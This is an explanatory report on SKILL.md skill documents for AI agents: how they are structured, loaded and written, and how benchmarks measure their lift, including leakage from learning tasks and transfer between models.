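# Transferring domain knowledge between AI agents with skill documents, and testing for memorised tasks

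## What is a skill document, and how does an agent use one?

A skill document, or skill for short, is a file of written instructions that an AI agent reads while it works. The file is usually named SKILL.md and covers a class of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms or checking invoices, rather than a single job. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it runs a command or opens a file, looks at the result, and chooses the next action. Because a skill is ordinary text, one agent can write it and another can read it, even if they run on different companies' models. Agents can therefore share knowledge of how to do a job without anyone retraining a model.

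If an agent scores higher on test tasks after being given a skill, that alone does not prove that the skill transferred knowledge. The skill may contain real knowledge of the domain. But its author may also have seen the test tasks and included details of them in the file, in which case the higher score predicts little about new work. Or the content may hardly matter, and the agent benefits simply from having more text in its prompt. Which explanation is true depends a good deal on what went into the file and how it got there.

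### What a skill folder contains

A language model cannot open files on its own. It needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and loads its skills. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 87 tasks for measuring what skills contribute, points out that a skill is neither model weights nor a working tool. It has an effect only through a harness that gives its instructions to the model.

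The format itself asks for little. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official text of the standard, requires a folder with a SKILL.md file in it, and two labelled fields at the top of that file. The name may have at most 64 characters. The description may have up to 1,024 and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Below these fields comes the body, which the author may write in any form, though the specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Optional subfolders can sit beside SKILL.md: `scripts` for code that the agent can run, `references` for longer documentation, `assets` for templates and data files. An invented skill for checking invoices could look like this:

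```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Compares supplier invoices with purchase orders. Use when
  the user supplies an invoice for approval.
---
1. Find the purchase order by order number, never by amount.
2. Run scripts/compare.py on both files to list the lines that differ.
3. Treat a difference under 1% as rounding. Report anything larger.
4. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, read references/currency.md.
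5. Before finishing, check that the lines add up to the invoice total.
```

A capable model has already learned what an invoice is, but it has to be told that this firm treats differences under 1% as rounding and that matching by amount has caused trouble before. The script saves the agent from writing the same comparison code each time. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) reports that staff noticed Claude, the company's model, kept writing the same script to put slides into the house style, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. The skills in that post range from about 100 lines, for writing status reports, to more than 2,500, for a pipeline that analyses RNA sequencing data.

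### How an agent loads a skill

Agents load skills in stages, an arrangement that its designers call progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the harness places only the name and description of each installed skill in the model's prompt. This takes around 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), so an agent can have hundreds of skills available. Suppose a user then submits an invoice for approval. The model matches the request to the description of invoice-check and issues a command to read SKILL.md. The whole body is then added to the prompt, which is why the specification recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. The agent then follows the instructions, and opens the currency file only if the invoice is in a foreign currency.

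Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, describes a PDF skill with the same structure. The skill's instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so an agent that only has to summarise a PDF doesn't need to read them. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, which the agent can run without loading the script or the PDF into its prompt.

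Loading skills in stages takes longer, since each stage needs another call to the model. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compared staged loading with putting every skill into the prompt in full. It reports that staged loading used fewer tokens and made the agent more reliable and better at choosing skills, but slower to answer.

Staged loading also makes the description important. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 SKILL.md files, treats it as the main way agents choose a skill. Some harnesses don't show the agent the full description. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent Skills*, the initial list of skills can take up at most about 2% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If the list is longer, Codex shortens the descriptions, and it may omit some skills if the collection is very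 large. Users can get around this by naming a skill in their request.

An agent can therefore have a skill installed and never open it, so a disappointing result may be due to an unread skill as easily as a bad one. Li and colleagues check for this by counting a task's skill as used only if the record of the run shows the agent reading or invoking it.

### Who writes skills, and from what

Human experts write many skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies precision as the strength of these skills, because an expert can state tacit judgment, conventions and safety rules exactly. However, experts write them slowly and have to keep them up to date.

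A model can instead write a skill in one attempt, from what it learned in training. This takes little work, but the document contains only what the model in some sense already had. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trace2Skill* that such drafts often lack the concrete failures and workarounds that only appear when an agent does the work. In their spreadsheet tests, agents with such a draft scored close to agents with no skill. Zhou and colleagues also describe two variants in which the model has more information to use. It can compile a skill from manuals and code repositories, or write one for a specific task when it is given that task.

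The remaining route is distillation, which starts from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's attempt at a task. In *Trace2Skill*, it contains the request, the agent's reasoning and tool use, the final output, and a mark for right or wrong. Such marks usually come from a verifier, a program that checks an agent's output and returns pass, fail or a score.

For their spreadsheet skills, Ni and colleagues ran an agent on 200 tasks and collected the trajectories. Separate calls to the same model then each read one trajectory and proposed a change to the skill. Where the attempt had failed, the model could inspect the files, compare the output with the correct answer and try out a fix, and it dropped any failure that it could not explain. Where the attempt had succeeded, it read the record once and noted habits worth keeping. The model finally merged the proposals in batches,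 then merged the merged versions, until a single set of edits remained. Its instructions were to prefer changes that recurred and to discard one-offs, because a correction that turns up in many independent attempts probably reflects the domain and not one odd task. (Comparison with correct answers helps the diagnosis, but it also puts those answers in front of the model that is writing the skill.)

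Distilling a skill changes no model weights, whereas distillation elsewhere in machine learning usually means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A skill's author (the agent or person that wrote it) can be different from its recipient (the agent that uses it). *D-Skill* (2026) compares the trajectories of a stronger and a weaker model on the same tasks and gathers the lessons into one skill for the weaker model. *Skill Transfer* (2026) starts with a skill that already works for a strong agent and edits it repeatedly, and the weak agent retries the same tasks after each edit.

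Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, describe this repeated revision in general form. In round t the agent works with the skill s(t), and its failures and scores make up the feedback F(t). An editor, which is a language model in their experiments, uses both to write a candidate skill, E(s(t), F(t)). If the candidate passes a check, such as scoring better on a set of trial tasks, it becomes s(t+1); otherwise the agent keeps s(t). Piao and colleagues allowed up to 20 rounds. Each edit responds to the failures of the latest round, so a skill revised many times has had many chances to pick up details specific to particular tasks.

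### Skills, fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning, the older way to give a model specialised knowledge, trains the model further on examples, which adjusts its weights. People can't read the knowledge in those weights as they would read a page, or transfer it to another vendor's model. A skill document leaves the weights unchanged and holds the knowledge as text that people can read, correct or delete. They can also search it for copied answers, a check with no simple equivalent for weights. However, the text takes up room in the prompt at every use, and it helps only an agent that can follow it.

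Retrieval also works through the prompt. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that best match a question. For the invoice task, it might supply the current rate of sales tax, while the skill supplies the order of the checks and the point at which a difference matters. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between factual context and guidance on procedure, and add that a skill can include code to run. Zhou and colleagues argue that choosing a skill is riskier than choosing a passage because the agent will act on the skill. A skill on the right subject may still not fit the tools or files at hand.

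The boundary between procedures and factual knowledge is not sharp. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) uses the same folders and staged loading for factual knowledge, with indexes that the agent uses to find the right document. Much of what people call domain knowledge also mixes the two. The 1% threshold in the invoice example is both a fact about the firm and a step in a procedure.

### From one company's format to a common one

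Agents stored reusable experience before SKILL.md existed. The forerunners Zhou and colleagues list include Voyager (2023), which saved the code from successful runs; ExpeL (2024), which drew written lessons from successes and failures; and Agent Workflow Memory (2025), which turned records of past runs into reusable workflows.

Anthropic launched Agent Skills for its own products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The same day, GitHub (2025) announced support in its Copilot coding assistant, which automatically picks up skills that a user has already set up for Claude Code. Willison (2025), a software developer, recorded that OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation within two days. He also called the standard "quite heavily under-specified", with some reason, since support for one optional field, the list of tools that a skill may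 use without asking, can differ between harnesses. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, a list of compatible products, also includes Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the standard and that one million skills have been published. Jones, in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, attributes the million to a single registry, while Li and colleagues found just over two million skills across the sources they searched. Jones also reports that engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills and use them with four different agents. Such sharing was awkward when each system stored its experience in its own format. However, a common format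 guarantees only that the second agent can load the file, so whether the file helps that agent has to be measured.

### Lift, learning tasks and held-out tasks

The basic measure is lift, the change in an agent's score when it has the skill:

lift = score with the skill − score without the skill

Both scores must come from the same agent on the same tasks, and the result is in percentage points (pp). For example:

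- Without the skill, the agent passes 12 of 40 tasks, a score of 30%.
- With the skill, it passes 18 of the same 40, a score of 45%, so the lift is 45 − 30 = +15 pp.

"The same agent" means the same model in the same harness, because changing either one alone can change the score. Li and colleagues start every run in a fresh copy of the same software environment. They aim for three runs of each task under each condition, since an agent may pass a task once and then fail it. They found an average lift of 16.6 pp from expert skills across 18 combinations of model and harness. They also report the lift as a share of the possible improvement. In the example above, the agent gained 15 of a possible 70 points, or about 21%.

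A lift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it was measured on. Learning tasks, which many papers call training tasks, are those whose trajectories or feedback shaped the skill. Held-out tasks were not used to write the skill or to choose it. Choosing counts because a method that produces ten drafts and keeps the one that scores best on some set of tasks has fitted the skill to that set, even if no draft mentions any of those tasks. Piao and colleagues therefore use separate sets for writing, choosing and final testing, and they keep the test set locked until every method's final skill has been chosen. Ni and colleagues used 200 spreadsheet tasks to write the skill and another 200 to test it.

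Held-out tasks can be similar to the learning tasks or very different from them. Piao and colleagues stayed within one type of task, for example testing a skill learned from bug fixes in some code repositories on bug fixes in others. Ni and colleagues also tested their spreadsheet skills on answering questions about tables. In either case, the experimenter computes lift separately for the learning tasks and the held-out tasks. If a skill adds 20 percentage points on its learning tasks and 2 on held-out ones, someone with new work like the held-out tasks can expect a gain of about 2 points.

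A skill written by a human expert may have no learning tasks in this sense, but the test tasks count as held-out only if the expert did not write the skill with them in mind. *SkillsBench* therefore requires contributors to write skills independently of the benchmark, using public repositories or their own earlier experience.

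## Do skill documents improve an agent's results at all?

Skill documents can improve an agent's results substantially, but the large gains come mostly from specialised tasks where someone has already supplied a good skill. The main example is *SkillsBench*, where skills raised results by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Public skills made almost no difference in a large test on software engineering, and slightly lowered results in one on web development.

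### SkillsBench: specialised tasks with expert skills

*SkillsBench* has 87 tasks across 8 domains. Each task comes with instructions, data files, a reference solution and a verifier, and the agent passes only if its output satisfies all the verifier's checks. Li and colleagues ran each task with and without its skills under 18 combinations of model and harness, with three trials each, for a total of 9,396 runs. They averaged the trials for each task, then averaged over the tasks. The mean pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

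All 18 combinations improved. The table shows eight of them, including the smallest and largest lifts.

| Model and harness | No skill (%) | With skill (%) | Lift (pp) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | +19.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | +15.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 | 19.1 |
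| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 | 28.7 |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | +25.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | +4.1 | 4.9 |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | +16.6 | 25.5 |

The last column expresses the lift as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (score with the skill − score without it) / (100 − score without it)

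For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the normalised gain is (66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2, or 37.0%. This measure makes strong and weak agents easier to compare, but absolute gains of very different sizes can produce the same value. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, and so does one that goes from 10% to 55%.

The gain from skills also depends on the harness. Three of the models ran both in their maker's own harness and in OpenHands, an open-source one, and all three gained more in their maker's. Claude Opus 4.7 gained about 7 points more there, although its scores without skills were nearly the same in both.

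Older papers often cite the first version of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026. It evaluated 7 combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks in 11 domains, with an average lift of 16.2 points. Since the later paper, the public results have grown to 24 combinations as of June 2026, according to BenchFlow's release page, *SkillsBench v1.1*.

Newer models still benefit. The *SkillsBench* leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI (2026, last updated in November) lists gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points from skill documents for ten models, including Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3. Results can vary considerably between test campaigns. Vals AI measured a gain of 21.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, where Li and colleagues had found 13.6.

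### Where the SkillsBench lift comes from

In the February version, the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. Gains in the later version also varied widely between tasks. In one task, the agent must use river data to find stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the skill, which describes the method US government hydrologists use and the functions that compute it, 68.5% passed. Another task requires filings that hedge funds submit to the US financial regulator. The skill explains where to find the filings and how to compare them across quarters. No run passed without it, and 68.5% passed with it.

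The ten tasks that improved most gained 67.0 points on average. They make up about a ninth of the 87 tasks but account for nearly half of the overall lift, contributing 7.7 of the 16.6 points (10 × 67.0 / 87 = 7.7).

The agent scored worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs on these tasks and found that some skills led the agent to follow a complicated procedure when a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own, or directed it to a tool it could not debug.

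Long skills also helped little. Tasks with short or medium-length skill text gained about 19 to 21 points, while the five tasks with the longest text gained 0.7. But the groups contain different tasks, so the longest skills may belong to tasks that are hard to help with. Rerunning the same tasks with shortened skills would test whether length itself does harm.

### Skills that the model writes for itself

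Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write useful skills themselves. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote a skill for it, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. All three combinations of model and agent software scored lower than they had with no skill: Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 in Codex by 11.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI by 11.5. Expert-written skills had raised the same three combinations' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

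To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of trajectories, mostly from tasks with extreme differences. Under Codex and Gemini CLI, ten of the twelve trajectories they describe show no sign that the agent looked at the generated skill. Under Claude Code, writing the skill could take up the whole run. In one case the agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

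Some skills that agents did use contained errors stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script that converted them, so the final mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the task's verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success came from a skill that leaked the answer by naming the components the agent had to repair.

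These findings explain individual failures better than they explain the average drop. A skill the agent never reads should barely change the score, so most of the 11-point drop under Codex and Gemini CLI remains unexplained. In the February version, where the agent wrote down its procedure and then solved the task in one go, the average loss was only 1.3 points. The experiment shows that this way of producing skills failed, but it is weak evidence that models cannot write useful ones, because the scores depended on whether the agent opened the skill and how much of the run was left, as well as on the quality of the text.

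### Public skills on software work

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tasks around 98 public software engineering skills, pairing each skill with a real code repository. A language model then read each skill and wrote ten requirements that the skill ought to help with, along with tests for each requirement. Agents attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, under four combinations of model and harness, which gave 3,920 pairs of attempts. The harness loaded the full skill at the start, so the agent could not overlook it.

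The average share of tests passed went from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it, and in 69% of the pairs the two results were identical. Han and colleagues also tested each skill separately. They averaged its ten differences and calculated how often an average that large would arise if the sign of each difference were random. At the usual threshold of 5%, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

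Han and colleagues point out that a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, because a modest benefit is easy to miss with ten requirements. The six significant results also need caution, since chance alone could produce up to about five among 98 tests at a 5% threshold. The near-zero average is more reliable because it is based on all 3,920 pairs.

Some individual effects look real. The skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's configuration, raised the score by 17.7 points, and the effect was positive under all four combinations. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. In the other 20 runs, agents wrote their own configuration loaders, which often failed the tests.

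A relevant skill can make an agent's results worse, as happened with one for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code. The task required the agent to save four files in a folder named `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for almost exactly the right kind of file, but with a different location. When given the skill, the agent copied the template, including its location, and failed 14 of the 16 checks.

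The first version of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, from March 2026, tested fewer skills and found similar results. Of 49 skills, 39 made no improvement, seven improved results by up to 30%, and three made results worse because their advice applied to other versions of the software. The average gain was 1.2%.

Skills made agents slightly worse at web development, on average, in *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026), which tested 31 public skills on 50 web projects, each a chain of 20 tasks that build on one another. Yang and Fan judged by hand which skills suited which projects, which gave 117 pairs, and ran each condition three times. An agent passed a task if it succeeded within two attempts. With skills, the average pass rate fell for all four models, from a drop of 1.3 points for GPT-5.1 to 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop for GPT-5.1 was within the range of chance. Depending on the model,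 results improved for between 17% and 36% of the pairs.

The clearest losses were on easy tasks, where scores fell by 4.0 to 10.7 points. Yang and Fan suggest that agents often fail such a task at first, then pass on the second attempt after changing a button label or a class name. If the skill prescribes those details, the agent repeats its mistake. They illustrate this with one traced run, so it remains a hypothesis. They also put the whole skill into every prompt, whereas agents normally open it when needed. For two of the four models, an irrelevant skill of the same length produced most of the same loss.

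Other skills in working use have done better. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compares 947 cases with and without production skills and finds that the skills raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.6%. The paper's headline figure is a larger gain of 21.3 points on a combined score, which also gives credit for reading the expected skill and following its workflow. An agent without the skill can hardly earn that credit, so accuracy is the fairer comparison.

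### When the agent has to find the skill

*SkillsBench* gives the agent the right skills for each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed this help in stages. They used 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks and a library of 34,198 public skills, and ran each task three times per condition. They first told the agent to load all of the task's own skills, then let it decide whether to load them. In the last two conditions, the agent had to search the library, first with the task's own skills included and then without them.

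| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must load the task's own skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| May open the task's own skills | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Searches a library that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Searches a library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain from skills shrank from 20.0 points to 3.0, and the other two models ended slightly below their scores with no skills. Claude lost most of its gain while the right skills were still available, because it did not find or open them. Even when it had only the task's own skills, it loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. Adding unrelated skills lowered that to 31%, and the pass rate to 43.5%. Kimi opened skills far more often and lost little until the task's own skills were removed from the library, when its score fell by 13.7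 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that these skills fit their tasks unusually closely. One task is to find the days on which certain river stations flooded. Its three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds, and code that counts the days. Li and colleagues required skills to serve a whole class of tasks and screened them for leaked solutions. Both descriptions can be right, because a skill that names the right data source helps with many flood questions but leaves little of this one to work out.

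On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind, searching the same library raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4%. The rate reached 65.5% when the agent first attempted each task and then rewrote the skills it had found to suit that task. Some of the extra gain may come from the additional attempt, which the agent without skills didn't get.

The most relevant skill is also not always the most useful one. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked candidate skills from public collections by relevance for 23 *SkillsBench* tasks that each have a single skill. In 23% of the comparisons, a lower-ranked candidate gave better results than the top one. Ranking the same candidates by how many of the task's required operations they supported raised the pass rate with the top choice by 4 to 6 points.

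*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a planned benchmark, should measure more directly how much agents lose by having to find skills themselves. It compares no skill, a skill chosen by a person, and a library that the agent must search, across four harnesses and 11 models. It tests each condition with and without memory of earlier tasks, since an agent that remembers a past success may no longer need the skill. As of November 2026, the benchmark has four research tasks, from materials science and biology, and no results.

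### Tasks fixed and tasks broken

A lift of zero can mean that a skill changed nothing. It can also mean that the skill helped on some tasks and did equal harm on others. If a task that fails without the skill and passes with it counts as fixed, and the reverse counts as broken, then:

lift = 100 × (tasks fixed − tasks broken) / number of tasks

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted both the tasks that skills fixed and the tasks they broke. They tested three sets of skills with three combinations of model and harness, on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. In one comparison, the skills fixed 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41. That is a net gain of 4 tasks out of 392, a lift of 1.0 percentage point, although the result changed on 86 tasks. Over all 18 comparisons, skills fixed 553 tasks and broke 324, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

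A set of skills that fixes more tasks can still have a lower lift if it also breaks more. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Treasury questions, one set fixed 12 tasks and broke 7, for a lift of 5.3 points, while another fixed 10 and broke 2, for a lift of 8.5 points.

Tank and Nama traced 59 of the 81 broken Treasury tasks to skills that led the agent to the wrong input. One question asks for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent read 549 for 1934 and 407 for 1946 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed one skill's directions for finding figures, read 949 for 1934, and subtracted correctly to get 542. In another 14 cases the agent never opened a skill, and Tank and Nama conclude that the skill descriptions in its prompt were enough to change the answer. One author classified all of these cases.

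The total of 324 broken tasks probably overstates the harm, because each condition ran only once. If an agent passes a task half the time, with or without the skill, then a quarter of the time it will pass without the skill and fail with it, and the task will look broken. Tank and Nama did not repeat the runs without skills, so we can't tell how much of the total is due to chance. At least 32 of the 243 broken spreadsheet tasks were counted as broken only because the grading software could not evaluate certain formulas.

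Their lifts, however, probably overstate the benefit, because a model wrote the skills from failures on the same benchmark tasks that the agents then repeated. Even so, only three of the 18 lifts remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets and were 11 to 12 points.

Pass/fail scores can also hide changes on tasks that the agent never solves. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) uses a checklist to give partial credit to 879 pairs of runs that failed both with and without a skill. The score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of pairs, and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

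### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things under the name of lift, as their designs show.

| Study | Tasks | Origin of the skills | How the agent gets them | Lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Specialised work in 8 domains | Curated for quality | Installed, opens them if it chooses | +16.6 |
| Han and colleagues | Software requirements built from each skill | Public | Loaded at the start | +0.3 |
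| Yang and Fan | Web projects | Public | In every prompt | −4.2 to −1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, last stage | *SkillsBench* tasks | Public | Searches a library | −2.0 to +3.0 |
| Tank and Nama | Treasury questions and spreadsheets | A model, from earlier failures | Installed, opens them if it chooses | +0.8 to +12.0 |

*SkillsBench* chose its tasks in a way that favours skills. Its reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submissions and rejected tasks that an agent could solve without guidance on procedure. Contributors had to confirm that a task was much easier with its skills. That is sensible for a benchmark of how well agents use skills, but it means the 16.6-point gain was measured on tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. The gain would probably be smaller on a random sample of someone's work.

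The model's existing knowledge seems to matter just as much. Agents passed 76.6% of the tests in *SWE-Skills-Bench* without any skill, and public code and documentation already cover most of what those skills teach. Few models will have learned the details of a hedge fund filing in the same way. The two benchmarks' results also differ less than their headline figures suggest, since the February version of *SkillsBench* found a lift of only 4.5 points for software engineering. However, a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large lift, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least in *SkillsBench* despite starting with the lowest score.

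The skills also differ in quality. Li and colleagues scored skills on a 12-point scale and chose those for their benchmark from the top quarter. The average score was 10.1 in the benchmark and 6.2 among public skills generally. This comparison is weak evidence of how much quality contributes, because the studies with public skills also used different tasks and models.

Liu and colleagues give better evidence on that point, and on how much benefit is lost when an agent has to search for skills, because they kept the tasks and models the same and changed only the skills and how the agent got them. On tasks where the right skill raised scores by 17 to 21 points, searching through tens of thousands of public skills raised them by at most 3. Searching cannot explain why the average score barely changed in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, because the harness there loaded every skill.

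## Does a skill written by one agent help another?

An early test used the skill library of Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that saved the code from its successful runs. Its developers gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, and set it four new tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe, in a fresh world. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. Voyager succeeded in all 12. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test could show that skills transfer between agent programs, but not between models.

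Recent studies have also tested skills on a different model from the one that wrote them. The skills helped in most comparisons, though the gain ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, and some agents did worse. Agents usually gained less from another model's skill than from one based on their own attempts, with some striking exceptions. Some of the large gains were measured on the same tasks the skill was learned from, so they may not carry over to new tasks.

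### The basic experiment

The experimenter fixes the recipient (its model, its harness and the test tasks) and changes only the origin of the skill. The recipient attempts the tasks with no skill, with another agent's skill, and with a skill of its own. These three scores give two lifts:

transfer lift = score with the other agent's skill − score with no skill

own lift = score with the recipient's own skill − score with no skill

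Suppose a recipient scores 40% with no skill, 52% with a borrowed skill and 58% with its own. The transfer lift is 12 points and the own lift is 18. Someone deciding whether to install the borrowed skill needs only the transfer lift. The own lift matters if they could also have the recipient practise on some tasks and write a skill from the results. For a fair comparison, both skills should come from the same learning tasks and a similar amount of revision.

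Neither formula includes the author's score. Even if an author scores 90% with its skill, that score does not measure how much the recipient gains.

A task that the skill's author practised on still counts as a learning task for a recipient that has never seen it, because the skill may contain details of the task.

A skill may also be credited to a model that didn't write it. In *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), several models attempt the tasks, but GPT-5.4-Mini analyses all the trajectories and writes all the skills. GPT-5.5 does the same job in the main experiments of *SKILLREVISE* (2026). A skill "from Qwen" in such a study describes Qwen's successes and failures in another model's words. Using a single writer keeps the quality of the writing roughly constant, but it doesn't test whether Qwen could have written a useful skill for other agents.

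All the recent results below come from papers that propose a new method for making skills and present transfer as evidence for it. Independent tests might find smaller gains.

### Transfer to held-out tasks

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on held-out tasks. In its method, an agent attempts a set of training tasks, and a model records recurring mistakes and successful strategies in a wiki. A model then uses the wiki to propose changes to the skill, and the system keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for each model and benchmark and averaged the test scores. They put the full skill in the recipient's prompt, so the recipient did not need to open it separately.

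One of their benchmarks, LiveMathematicianBench (LiveMath), consists of multiple-choice mathematics questions, which the models answer without tools. The skills came from 35 training questions and 18 validation questions, and the test used 124 others. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Recipient | No skill | Own skill | Skill from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
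|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 29.1 | 49.7 | – | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 | – | 65.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 | 56.7 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.0 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 73.9 | – |

All 12 borrowed skills raised the recipient's score, by 24.8 to 40.9 points, and ten beat the recipient's own skill. The model that wrote the skill did not have to be the stronger one. A skill written by Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest of the five models, more than doubled Gemma-4-31B's score.

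Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores alone don't show what the skills taught. The test questions have the same format as the training questions, so advice on weighing the answer options might help as much as advice on mathematics.

The other four benchmarks gave smaller average gains. Borrowed skills added about 20 points on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks done through text commands), 11 on web search questions, 11 on spreadsheets, and 2.5 on questions about long Treasury documents. Across all five benchmarks, 49 of the 56 transfers raised the recipient's score. The seven losses were all on spreadsheets or Treasury documents. In the worst case, a skill from Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's spreadsheet score from 50.5% to 18.1%, so borrowing a skill for spreadsheet tasks carries considerable risk despite the average gain.

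Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, found smaller but steadier gains. Their skills combine general rules for planning and checking, advice for particular situations, notes on tools, and scripts. They developed skills separately with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both in Claude Code, then swapped the skills between the two models. They tested this on six benchmarks, each with separate training and test tasks.

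| Benchmark | GLM-5.2: own lift (pp) | GLM-5.2: transfer lift (pp) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: own lift (pp) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: transfer lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (Treasury documents) | +5.7 | +1.0 | +9.3 | +4.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench2 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.1 | +3.9 |
| SealQA (web search) | +8.2 | +3.5 | +7.6 | −3.3 |
| LiveMathBench | +4.7 | +2.8 | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| SWE-Pro (software) | +8.2 | +3.3 | +6.3 | +2.6 |
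| AutomationBench (business workflows) | +12.1 | +8.4 | +14.6 | +5.8 |
| Mean | +7.6 | +4.2 | +9.5 | +4.2 |

The borrowed skill helped in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other, GLM's skill lowered DeepSeek's score on SealQA from 51.8% to 48.5%. On average, DeepSeek's skills helped GLM 55% as much as GLM's own skills did, and GLM's skills helped DeepSeek 44% as much as DeepSeek's own. A borrowed skill did better than the recipient's own only on LiveMathBench, a different set of problems from LiveMath. Some of the gains, such as 1.0 point on OfficeQA, are small enough that they could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for 11 gains out of 12.

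Ma and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, and its results are the most mixed. They used six models and four benchmarks: ALFWorld, simulated science experiments, web navigation, and social situations. On each benchmark, every model tried the skills based on each of the other five models' runs. This gave 120 combinations of author, recipient and benchmark, each scored on a shared set of 100 held-out tasks. The recipient's score did not fall in 70% of the combinations, and it rose by more than 5 points in 42%.

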